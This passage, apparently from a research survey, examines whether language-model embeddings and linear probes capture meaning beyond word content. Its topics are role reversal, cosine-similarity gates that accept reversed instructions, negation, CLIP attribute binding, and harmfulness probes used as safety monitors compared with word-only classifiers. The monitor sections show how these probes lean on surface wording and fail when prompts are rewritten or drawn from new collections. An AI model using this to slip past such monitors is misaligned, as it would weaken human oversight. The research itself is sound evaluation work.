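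*A Bag of Concepts?* is the closest recent test of role reversal. It tested Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma-3 models, with 12 billion and 27 billion weights, on 2,400 sentences. The sentences included actives, passives, relative clauses and two other constructions, with each role in both first and second position. Qwen answered questions such as "Who treated someone?" correctly 79% of the time, the smaller Gemma 88% and the larger one 99%. Only the larger Gemma had been trained to follow instructions.

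The answers still reflect word content as well as role. For one group of four sentences, the paper gives the log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer", which are positive when the model prefers "doctor":

| Sentence | Correct answer | Log-odds of "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Doctor | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Doctor | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Lawyer | −1.00 |
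| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Lawyer | −2.38 |

The model gives the correct answer the higher probability every time. But the four values average +3.4, so word content biases the model towards "doctor" regardless of role, presumably because doctors usually do the treating. In this example, role shifts the log-odds by about 5.1 in either direction from this average, and position shifts them by only 0.4.

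The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' vectors. Probes trained and tested on the same pair of nouns identified a given noun's role with 98% to 99% accuracy from the vector at the sentence's last token. This is far better than Denning and colleagues' hidden-unit scores, but the improvement could come from the larger models or from the question being easier for a linear probe. The researchers also held out no sentence structures, so the probes might have learned which role the noun has in each familiar type of sentence.

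With new noun pairs, accuracy at the last token fell to 28%, well below chance. The paper attributes this to the design of the test. One likely problem is that the probe has to classify whether a particular noun is the agent, but its input doesn't specify which noun. The probe can learn from the training labels that "doctor" is the target in the pair "doctor" and "nurse", but those labels don't show which noun is the target in a new pair such as "driver" and "passenger".

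The vector at the noun's own token does identify the noun in question, and probes there scored 59% to 64% on new pairs. These models process text from left to right, which limits how high the scores can be. In "the doctor treated the lawyer" and "the doctor was treated by the lawyer", the first noun's vector is computed from "the doctor" alone. The noun's role is still undecided at that point, so a probe can only guess it. If this applies to half of the test nouns, the highest possible score is about 75%.

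The probe may also have lowered the score. For Qwen, the probe scored 59.4% with the full vector but 71.3% with a random selection of 16 directions from it. The selection can't contain more information than the full vector, so the full-vector probe had probably fitted details of the training nouns that didn't apply to new ones. The 71.3% is close to the likely maximum, which suggests that Qwen records roles in a form that extends to new nouns.

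The paper's main question was whether roles are visible in a small part of the vector that researchers can translate into words. For nouns seen in training, probes on this part identified the role 57% to 59% of the time, slightly less often than probes on a random part of the same size. A safety monitor might use the translated words to detect what a model is planning, but it could list "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" without showing whether the model plans to deceive the user or vice versa.

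## Similarity scores: shared words against shared meaning

Most applications compare embeddings by cosine similarity rather than using probes. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their norms. Tacheny (2026) explains in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* that search engines, caches and duplicate filters often accept a pair of texts when its cosine reaches a fixed threshold. A high cosine is meant to show that the texts agree, but it can also result from their sharing most of their words. Denning and colleagues, for example, found that sentences were usually closer to their role-reversed versions than to their passives in the language models they tested.

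### Why a natural test set misleads

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Reversals scored about 0.72 against the original text, and full restatements scored about 0.06. On a test set of such pairs, a score that only counted shared words would therefore rate reversals as closer in meaning to the original than restatements.

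Frias separates word overlap from meaning with a two-by-two design. Each original text has four variants, which either keep or reverse its decision and share either many or few of its words. The table shows invented variants of "Keep the door locked at night" with cosine similarities from an imaginary encoder.

| Variant | Decision | Jaccard index | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the door bolted at night. | Same | 0.71 | 0.90 |
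| Keep the door unlocked at night. | Opposite | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| The entrance must be secured after dark. | Same | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Leave the entrance open once evening comes. | Opposite | 0.08 | 0.65 |

Whether word overlap is high or low, this encoder gives a higher score to the variant that keeps the same decision. But a researcher who collected only the two most natural variants, "unlocked" and "secured after dark", would see 0.85 for the reversal and 0.70 for the restatement, and might conclude that the encoder gives higher scores to opposite meanings than to shared ones.

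Frias reports results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen pair that agrees scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that disagrees, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect score is 1, and 0 means that every pair that disagrees scores higher than every pair that agrees. The imaginary encoder has an AUROC of 0 on the natural variants and 1 within each level of overlap.

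### Nine encoders on matched pairs

The test set covers two tasks: whether two hypotheses agree, and whether a rewritten instruction keeps the original's constraint. Each task has ten original texts with four variants each, so there are 80 pairs, ten in each cell of the design. Frias ran nine encoder configurations (seven models, two of them in two versions), which gives 18 results for each comparison.

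| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| High against low overlap, same decision | 0.975–1.000 |
| Restatements against high-overlap reversals (the naive test) | 0.000–0.040 |
| Same against opposite decision, overlap held fixed | 0.440–0.815 |
| Paraphrases against reversals at high overlap, best two encoders | 0.79–0.90 |

On the naive test, the AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 cases, the same result that counting shared words would give. When word overlap was held fixed, the same encoders ranged from chance to moderately good, with median AUROCs of 0.740 and 0.728 on the two tasks. The test set therefore caused the apparent reversal of meaning.

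Frias made the same mistake during the study, at first concluding that encoders barely register reversals because reversing a text had moved its embedding less than restating it in all 180 comparisons. When word overlap was held fixed, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons, and Frias dropped the claim.

This is a small study by a single author, with labels from one annotator and texts from one language model. For an encoder that can't distinguish paraphrases from reversals at all, AUROC on ten pairs against ten has a standard error of about √(21/1,200), or 0.13. The best of nine such encoders would score about 0.70 by luck. The top scores on the first task, 0.90 and 0.895, are well above that, and the same two encoders scored 0.79 and 0.82 on the second, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

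These scores still don't establish that the encoders represent compositional meaning. The design controls for the number of words two texts share, but not for which words differ. "Bolted" is close in meaning to "locked", while "unlocked" is the opposite of "locked", so fixed word vectors might distinguish the two variants without any information about how the words combine. Running a bag-of-words average on the same pairs would show how much of the 0.79–0.90 depends on more than the individual words.

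The study is more conclusive about thresholds. In the imaginary encoder, a threshold of 0.80 accepts both high-overlap variants and rejects both low-overlap ones, so it is right half the time. Getting all four right would take one threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 at high overlap and another between 0.65 and 0.70 at low overlap. For the real encoders, the best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between the two overlap levels. Frias also tried five thresholds from existing software and tools. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on agreeing and disagreeing pairs, never exceeded 70%, and its median was 52.5%.

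Frias also audited a working system that was meant to catch changes in meaning by flagging any rewrite whose cosine fell below 0.60. It flagged none of 56 harmful rewrites, because all scored above 0.83. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. The system also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, so part of the problem was that the threshold was too low to reject any. But no other threshold would have raised balanced accuracy above 58%.

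### Other tests of negation and small changes

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and added a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. Across eight embedding models, the first sentence was closer to its negation than to the second sentence in 99.27% of cases when the pair was unrelated, and in 51.57% when the pair was roughly equivalent. When people had rated the pair as nearly identical in meaning, the second sentence was closer in 77.25% of cases.

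The last figure is much better than Frias's naive result, probably because Cao's paraphrases keep more of the original wording. "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and its paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" have a Jaccard index of 0.5. Adding "not" to the first sentence gives a negation that has an index of 0.875 with the original, so the negation still scores higher than the paraphrase, but by less than in Frias's texts. Of the nine models Cao lists for this example, eight gave the negation a higher cosine than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same cosine.

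Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, compared two changes of equal size, inserting "not" and inserting an article such as "the", at random places in a sentence. They measured how much the two distributions of cosines overlapped, from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical). On short Dutch descriptions of skills, a Dutch version of BERT scored 0.02, and the multilingual encoder LaBSE scored 0.20. TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight, scored 0.30. It can separate the insertions because "not" and articles differ in frequency, so only the encoders' improvement on 0.30 could reflect meaning. Random insertion also produces many ungrammatical sentences, which makes that improvement harder to interpret.

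Small changes other than negation also cause problems. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor with similar wording but a different meaning. A model passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Two recent embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but struggled when it changed an attribute or a relation, such as by turning "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" into "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake".

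The distractors share more words with the original, so a score based only on word overlap would fail this test. Passing is therefore good evidence that the score reflects something besides shared words. If an encoder fails, word overlap outweighed the difference in meaning in the similarity score, but the embedding may still encode that difference.

Rizwan and colleagues also trained probes to identify each token from its vector. Tokens were hardest to identify in the middle layers, yet shared wording caused the most errors there. A low word-content score therefore doesn't mean that wording no longer affects cosine similarity.

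Retrieval shows a similar weakness. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tested search systems before and after adding texts with negated facts. On one measure of how much relevant information the top 20 results covered, two recent embedding models lost more than BM25, which matches words, on all six datasets. On the dataset with the largest losses, the embedding models lost 0.27 and 0.25, and BM25 lost 0.13. These losses don't show which system was better afterwards.

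### What the cosine can hide

Two opposite texts can have a high cosine even if their embeddings record the difference, because the difference can lie in a direction that barely affects the cosine but that a probe can still pick out. Suppose every embedding has a norm of 1 and records a decision as +0.1 or −0.1 in one direction. If two texts differ only in the decision, this direction contributes −0.01 to their cosine and the other components contribute 0.99, for a total of 0.98. A linear probe could still identify the decision every time. With the cosine of 0.9608 for the study-drug instructions, the values could be as large as +0.14 and −0.14.

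Cao found evidence that embeddings contain more than plain cosine similarity shows. Using training examples, Cao calculated how much each dimension helped to place a paraphrase closer than a negation to the original sentence, then gave the more helpful dimensions more weight without changing the embeddings themselves. On a benchmark that combines negation with antonyms, where guessing scores 33%, the average for eight models rose from 59% to 74% with 200 training examples and to 75% with 1,000. Some of the gain may be specific to the benchmark, because weights learned from simple negations raised the score by only 2.4 points.

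Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared cosines and probes directly. They represented each sentence in three ways: as the average of its token vectors, the vector of the special token that BERT-type models add at the start, and the vector of a random token. They trained linear probes on 216 tasks covering grammar, meaning and reasoning.

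In the model Electra, the average and the special token's vector were almost at right angles, so their cosine was close to 0. Yet probes on the two performed similarly, scoring 0.931 and 0.875 on a task about gender agreement in words such as "himself" and "herself". In RoBERTa, the two vectors were very close together, but the probes scored 0.696 and 0.336.

A probe trained to detect phrase structure in Electra's averaged token vectors also worked on its special-token vectors, even though the cosine similarity between the two was near 0. Both must therefore record that structure in much the same way, so cosine similarity is a poor guide to what a probe can find in these embeddings. However, Nastase and Merlo compared different vectors for the same sentence and left out encoders trained specifically for similarity, so their results don't show how well cosine similarity works for comparing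 different sentences with those encoders.

### Colours and objects in CLIP

CLIP is the clearest example of the difference between a similarity score and the vectors it compares. It has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and captions a high cosine similarity. When an image shows an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP often fails to score the correct caption higher than "a blue square and an orange triangle". Researchers have therefore described it as a bag-of-words model.

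Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested the text and image embeddings separately in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*. They trained a linear probe for each object to predict its colour or other attribute, then tested the probes on combinations not used in training. The table compares the probes' accuracy with CLIP's accuracy at choosing between the correct caption and the swapped one, where guessing scores 0.50.

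| Images and encoder | Guessing (probe) | Text probe | Image probe | Caption choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes, CLIP | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Coloured shapes, bag-of-words baseline | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.66 | – |
| Animals, attribute linked to position, CLIP | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Animals, attribute independent of position, CLIP | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The embeddings encode which attribute belongs to which object, but comparing image embeddings with text embeddings barely uses this information. In the first set of animal pictures, attributes depended on position, so an image probe could succeed by locating the animal. Koishigarina and colleagues made the second set to remove this shortcut, and the probe still scored 0.95.

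Koishigarina and colleagues built their bag-of-words baseline by giving CLIP's encoders new random weights and training them to predict which colours were present, without linking colours to objects, instead of taking the usual average of word vectors. If an embedding recorded only the colours, a probe for one object's colour would have to guess between two, except when both objects had the same colour. That happens in one of eight combinations, so the probe would score 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2, or about 56%.

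The baseline's 85% and 66% are higher than a true bag of colours would score, so these encoders must have kept some information about which colour went with which object, much as the random encoders of 2018 kept information about word order. Training an encoder to predict a bag of words doesn't guarantee that it discards other information. CLIP beats the baseline by 15 points on text and 30 on images, and it beats a true bag of colours by more.

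The text result is also limited because the captions are so simple. They all have the form "red cube and blue sphere", with each colour directly before its object, so the probe needs only information about adjacent words. Captions such as "the cube beside the blue sphere is red" would be a harder test.

Koishigarina and colleagues then kept both encoders frozen and replaced the dot product i·t of an image embedding i and a text embedding t with i·(At), where A is a matrix trained with swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 0.58 to 0.95 on the shapes and from 0.50 to 0.94 on the second set of animals. A matrix can't add information about a particular caption, so the information needed to choose the right one was already in the embeddings.

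Negation seems to follow a similar pattern. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the text embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for various concepts. The differences pointed in similar directions (average cosine 0.62). Used alone, they tended to rank images without the concept above images with it (AUROC 0.70). According to the paper, the text embeddings therefore encode negation, but the model fails in how it matches them with images. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found a negation direction in CLIP's embeddings and used it to adjust them for negated queries.

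A consistent direction for "not" shows that the embedding records the word, but doesn't show that it records what the word applies to. The 2018 negation task had the same gap between detecting "not" and finding the verb it negated. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested this in encoders for sound and text. In the WAVE-7B model, text embeddings still had a similarity of 0.90 when a different one of the mentioned sounds was negated, so the negation was only loosely tied to a particular sound.

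### When a simple probe finds little more

When cosine similarity identifies paraphrases poorly, a linear probe doesn't always do much better. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) used PAWS, a paraphrase dataset with swapped words, and matched word overlap between paraphrases and other pairs. Overlap alone then scored an AUROC of roughly 0.5. Cosine similarity scored 0.55–0.65 for most embedding models and 0.70 for the best. A linear probe added only 0.01–0.02 for the two embedding models with reported probe results.

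Deng also gave language models both sentences as a single text. A linear probe on the last token's vector scored 0.90–0.96 for most of the larger models, and fell to chance when an unrelated sentence replaced the second one. Deng concludes that a model computes whether two sentences have the same meaning by processing them together, and that this is not a property of their separate embeddings.

Deng trained a linear probe on the two separate vectors joined end to end, and its near-chance score is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Like the linear classifiers that Ettinger and colleagues ruled out for role questions, the probe can only add two separate scores, one for each vector, so it can't check whether the sentences match.

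One of Deng's other probes compared the two vectors using the products and differences of their matching numbers, but it scored only about 0.51–0.62 on the main language models. Another, with hidden layers, reached 0.72–0.75 on several models after training on 49,000 pairs, about forty times as many as the probe on the combined text needed. The separate vectors therefore contain some of the relevant information, but in a form that is hard for these probes to extract.

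This differs from Frias's result, where two encoders separated paraphrases from reversals with an AUROC of up to 0.90. The difference may be because Frias's reversals often replace a word with its opposite, whereas PAWS mostly rearranges the same words, so word content is much less useful there.

One remedy is to train an encoder on the difficult pairs. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) does this for negation, using examples written by a language model. However, Deng found that training three encoders on PAWS raised their AUROC on PAWS to 0.87–0.93 but lowered it from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74 on duplicate questions with matched overlap.

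### Which claims need a probe

A similarity test is the right way to find out what a system based on cosine similarity will do. Deng simulated a question-answering service whose database contained sentences with the same words as a query but a different meaning. For queries with such a near-copy, cosine similarity ranked the right entry first only 47% of the time. When the right entry was missing, the service still gave an answer 99% of the time. The service would make these errors even if a probe could recover the correct meaning from the embeddings.

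A researcher also has to vary word overlap and meaning separately, as Frias did, to attribute such errors to shared words. The result applies only to the encoder and the method of comparing vectors that were tested. A cosine threshold needs a separate test, because Tacheny found that the same value can accept most pairs with one model and few with another.

Claims about what an embedding contains need to be tested with a probe, because a similarity test can't show that information is missing, as CLIP's captions demonstrate. For the child with the spoon and the cupcake, a researcher could train a probe to identify which object the child is holding, test it on new objects and sentence structures, and compare it with word-content and word-order baselines. If the probe beat those baselines, the embedding would contain usable information about the relation, even if the wrong sentence still had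 the higher cosine similarity.

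## Harmfulness probes compared with classifiers that see only the words

Researchers now train probes on language models' internal vectors to recognise abstract properties of a prompt, such as harmful intent. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) explains that probes used as monitors require less computation than sending every prompt to a second model, because they use vectors the monitored model has already computed. But harmful prompts tend to contain different words from harmless ones, so a probe that detects only those words can appear to detect intent. The same paper reports that standard probes often misclassify harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms.

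The word-content baseline for harmfulness probes is a classifier that receives only the text. In a September 2025 study, this classifier scored nearly as well as the probes. In two October 2026 studies, the probes outperformed it, sometimes by a wide margin, on prompts whose words are poor predictors of the correct label.

### How a text-only classifier works

Most text-only classifiers count the words in a prompt or its n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words. Naive Bayes then adds up the evidence from each word w:

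score = log₂(P(harmful)/P(harmless)) + Σ log₂(P(w | harmful)/P(w | harmless)).

The first term compares how common the two labels are in the training data. Each of the other terms compares how frequent one word is in harmful and harmless training prompts. If the total is positive, the classifier labels the prompt harmful.

Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are equally common, "kill" is 8 times as frequent in harmful prompts, and "Python" is 16 times as frequent in harmless ones. If the other words are neutral, "How can I kill a Python process?" scores log₂ 8 − log₂ 16 = 3 − 4 = −1, so the classifier correctly labels it harmless without any information about how the words combine. Counting word pairs would add a little information about word order, which single-word counts lack.

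*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a classifier that sees only the words as a lower bound on what wording alone reveals, since a better word-based method might find more. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only if it beats both a text-only classifier and always giving the most common answer.

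### Nearly equal scores on ordinary data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts, using at most 500 from each, and kept a fifth for testing. Their probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. Its input was the last token's vector from the final layer of a Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5 model.

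The probes scored above 98% on every combination of model and data. Naive Bayes, using single words and word pairs, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes may have learned surface patterns instead of harmfulness.

Similar scores don't prove that two classifiers use the same cues. Suppose a test set has 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and an alarming word occurs in 48 of the harmful ones and two of the harmless ones. A classifier that detects only the word scores 96%, and one that recognises harm perfectly scores 100%. They give the same answer to 96 prompts but use different cues. Because Naive Bayes scores highly on these test sets, we can't use them to tell which cue a probe uses.

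Probes on the models' first layer provide further evidence that the data were easy. They scored 94% to 98% on the collections used for training, even though a model has done little to combine the words by that layer.

### What tests on other data add

Wang and colleagues then tested probes on data from other sources and on rewritten prompts. In each test set in the table, every example has the same correct answer.

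| Test prompts | Correct answer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly, a new harmless collection | Harmless | 79–95% |
| HarmBench, a new harmful collection | Harmful | 0–31% |
| AdvBench, a new harmful collection | Harmful | 0–43% |
| Harmful prompts rewritten with harmless content | Harmless | 8–37% |
| The harmless rewrites after paraphrasing | Harmless | 83–100% |
| Harmless prompts with alarming words | Harmless | 20–60% |

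A classifier that always answered "harmless" would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on HarmBench, so neither score means much alone. The average of the two was between 45% and 58% for every model and training set, close to the 50% that guessing would give. A probe that had learned a general concept of harm should have done much better.

However, these accuracies depend on the threshold at which a probe labels a prompt harmful. If every score is lower on a new collection, accuracy on harmful prompts can fall to zero even when the probe still ranks them above harmless ones. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts, so it would distinguish a poor threshold from a loss of information.

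A language model rewrote the prompts by replacing the harmful content and keeping the grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of the rewrites harmful, so they did not depend only on the harmful terms. When the language model paraphrased the rewrites, the probes correctly labelled most of the paraphrases harmless. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes relied on the phrasing of instructions.

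The first of these results is stronger than the second. On Dolly, HarmBench and AdvBench, the probes labelled most prompts harmless, whatever their content. This tendency could explain some of the improvement after paraphrasing. The rewrites also don't show whether the probes used the same cues as Naive Bayes, because "How to make a bread" still has most of the original words. Comparing the predictions of the probes and Naive Bayes prompt by prompt would test this more directly.

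*The Illusion of Intent* tested the probes' reliance on words by removing the most predictive ones. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which the paper takes as evidence that the probes relied on surface cues. But a probe with no useful information left would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked the harmful prompt below the harmless one in more than 90% of pairs, so the remaining text still separated the two classes, but in the wrong direction. The drop shows that the probes depended on the removed words, but it doesn't show that the model's vectors contained nothing else.

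Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, so they can recognise harmfulness in these prompts. It is less clear whether the probe had access to that judgement, because the models answered with the safety question in their input. A model may work out the answer only when asked, much as Deng's models compared two sentences far better when they received both in one text.

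### When both classes contain alarming words

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used prompts that make the words less informative. The study mainly tested whether a probe still works on later versions of the same model, and it mostly did. It also compared the probes with text-only classifiers on four base models, three from Qwen2.5 and one from Llama 3.1.

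The training data came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts contain alarming words, and the unsafe ones use the same words in harmful requests. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is paired with "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping matching safe and unsafe types together, and tested the classifiers on each group after training them on the other seven. This prevented a classifier from being tested on a contrast, such as "person" and "process", that it had learned in training.

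| Classifier on XSTest | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prompt length | 0.508 |
| Single words | 0.679 |
| Single words and word pairs | 0.680 |
| Sequences of three to five characters | 0.728 |
| Probes on the four models | 0.878–0.931 |

Every probe beat the character-based classifier on all eight groups, by an average of 0.15 to 0.20. The eight comparisons are not independent because they share most of their training data, but a consistent advantage in all four models is unlikely to be luck. Words alone were still useful on some XSTest groups. The word-pair classifier scored 0.96 on one group but 0.52 on another.

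Tsatsos then used prompts from OR-Bench to test classifiers trained on all of XSTest. Of these prompts, 1,319 sound harmful but are labelled safe, and 655 are labelled toxic. The best text-only classifier scored 0.640.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Margin over text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.20 |

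For Llama, the 95% intervals of the probe and the text-only classifier overlap, so the probe's margin is weak evidence that it detects anything beyond the words. The Qwen2.5-32B probe kept its full advantage, perhaps because of the model's size, but one large model isn't enough to establish that. The labels came from OR-Bench's own moderation process, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

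The most informative comparison changes only the harmless prompts. The probes scored 0.944 to 0.998 when Tsatsos used ordinary instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", but 0.669 to 0.840 when the harmless prompts sounded harmful. Near-perfect scores with ordinary instructions therefore don't show that a probe can tell harmful prompts from ones that only sound harmful.

At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sound harmful, and at most 3% of the ordinary instructions. When Tsatsos set a threshold that flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes flagged only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Scores can evidently shift between collections, which may explain part of the large drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues found.

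### Queries with misleading wording

Words can also mislead probes for properties other than harm. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained linear probes to predict what an AI agent would need to do to answer a query. Each query has three labels: whether the answer requires outside information, whether it requires processing such as arithmetic, and whether the request changes something, as booking a flight does. The probes received the vector of the last prompt token, before the model began its answer.

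The baselines used the same 1,600 training queries. One counted single words and word pairs, and another also counted short character sequences. A third was a classifier trained on embeddings from E5, a sentence encoder.

The main test had 920 queries. A further 220 contained wording that suggested the wrong answer for one label. One of these is a request for the number of USB-C cables in a report called "Current Stock". The title suggests a need to look up live stock figures, but the query already includes the number, 44.

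The table shows accuracy on the misleading queries for the label that each one targeted. The probe used Llama 3.1 8B.

| Targeted label | Queries | Words and word pairs | Words and characters | E5 embedding | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside information | 77 | 61.04% | 64.94% | 55.84% | 72.73% |
| Processing | 70 | 44.29% | 44.29% | 55.71% | 67.14% |
| Changes something | 73 | 79.45% | 76.71% | 75.34% | 97.26% |
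| All targeted labels | 220 | 61.82% | 62.27% | 62.27% | 79.09% |

Overall, the probe was right on 174 queries and each baseline on 136 or 137. That difference would be about four standard errors if the results came from separate samples, so it is unlikely to be luck and is good evidence that the model's vector provided usable information beyond what the baselines could use.

The probe scored highest, at 97.26%, on whether a request changes something, which is also the label closest to word content. Choo and colleagues assigned this label from the explicit verbs in the query and ignored what the user might intend to do next, so "Find a hotel" doesn't count as a change even if the user plans to book one. A classifier could do well by recognising which words serve as verbs, so this score is weaker evidence about meaning than the lower scores on the other two labels.

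The selection of queries may also have favoured the probe. One language model wrote the misleading queries, and each query had to pass checks that included labelling by another model that did not see the intended answer. The final set may therefore contain mostly queries that language models handle well. Choo and colleagues describe the set as a targeted stress test, not an exhaustive measure of robustness.

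With four examples in the prompt, Choo and colleagues' models named all three labels correctly for 54% to 69% of the main test queries, compared with 92.5% to 94.8% for the probes. Wang and colleagues found the opposite on new data, where asking the models directly worked and probes failed. One likely reason for the difference is that harmfulness is a familiar concept, while Choo and colleagues' labels follow special rules that the probes could learn from 1,600 examples.

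### How well the words predict the label

The three studies are easier to reconcile after accounting for how well the words alone predict the label in each test set. The table shows what share of the gap between the best text-only score and a perfect score the probes closed. This is Garg's normalised score, with the best text-only score counted as zero.

| Test set | Best text-only score | Probes | Share of gap closed |
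|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (AUROC) | 0.728 | 0.878–0.931 | 55–75% |
| OR-Bench (AUROC) | 0.640 | 0.669–0.840 | 8–56% |
| Capability queries, main test (all three labels correct) | 86.0% | 92.5–94.8% | 46–63% |
| Capability queries, misleading wording (all three labels correct) | 38.6% | 58.2–62.3% | 32–39% |

The probes' margin over the baselines on the capability queries grew from at most 9 points in the main test to at least 19 with misleading wording, but the share of the gap they closed fell. The margin grew because the misleading words lowered the baselines' scores more than the probes', so it doesn't show that the probes performed better on the harder test set.

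By the same reasoning, the small margins in Wang and colleagues' study don't show that their probes added little. If Naive Bayes scores 95% and a probe scores 98%, the probe makes 60% fewer errors. The probes' failure on new collections is stronger evidence against them, because it suggests that whatever they added was specific to the training data.

Other results fit this explanation. Lee and Kondor found that word-based classifiers did well on some standard safety benchmarks, particularly when distinctive keywords were in both the training and test sets. The classifiers did much worse when the researchers held out keywords or matched the two classes on vocabulary. Within a single data set, *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found that probes for types of reasoning step beat the best text-only classifier overall in three models, but not for steps that break a problem into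 parts, which tend to use stock phrases.

### What a text-only baseline leaves out

A classifier based on word counts treats "locked" and "bolted" as unrelated. If only "locked" occurs in its training data, it can't use "bolted" as evidence. A language model has learned from a large amount of text that the two words are similar, so a probe trained on the model's representations can apply what it learned about one word to the other. Some of the probe's advantage over the classifier may therefore come from better information about individual words, as when averaged word vectors beat Naive Bayes on tense in 2018.

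This matters most in Tsatsos's comparison, where the text-only classifiers had to learn their vocabulary from at most 450 short prompts. An average of pre-trained word vectors would be a fairer baseline, because it reflects which words are similar but not the order of words in the prompt. Choo and colleagues' E5 baseline is also pre-trained, and it did no better overall than word counts on the misleading queries, so knowledge of synonyms is a less likely explanation for their probe's 17-point lead.

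Word order is harder to rule out as an explanation for a probe's success. Word pairs capture only the order of neighbouring words, and most pairs in a test prompt will be missing from a small training set. Adding word pairs raised Tsatsos's score on XSTest only from 0.679 to 0.680, but this may be because 450 prompts were too few to learn from them. A probe could therefore beat every text-only classifier here by using word order, without representing who does what to whom.

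Ettinger and colleagues used a stricter check in 2018, building their role and negation sentences so that a bag-of-words average scored at chance. The text-only classifiers scored well above chance on both XSTest and OR-Bench, so part of each probe's score could still come from words. Conditional probing, which gives the baseline's information to both classifiers, would be stricter than subtracting one score from the other. Testing for meaning beyond word order as well would require a baseline that includes word order and prompts that vary order and intent separately.
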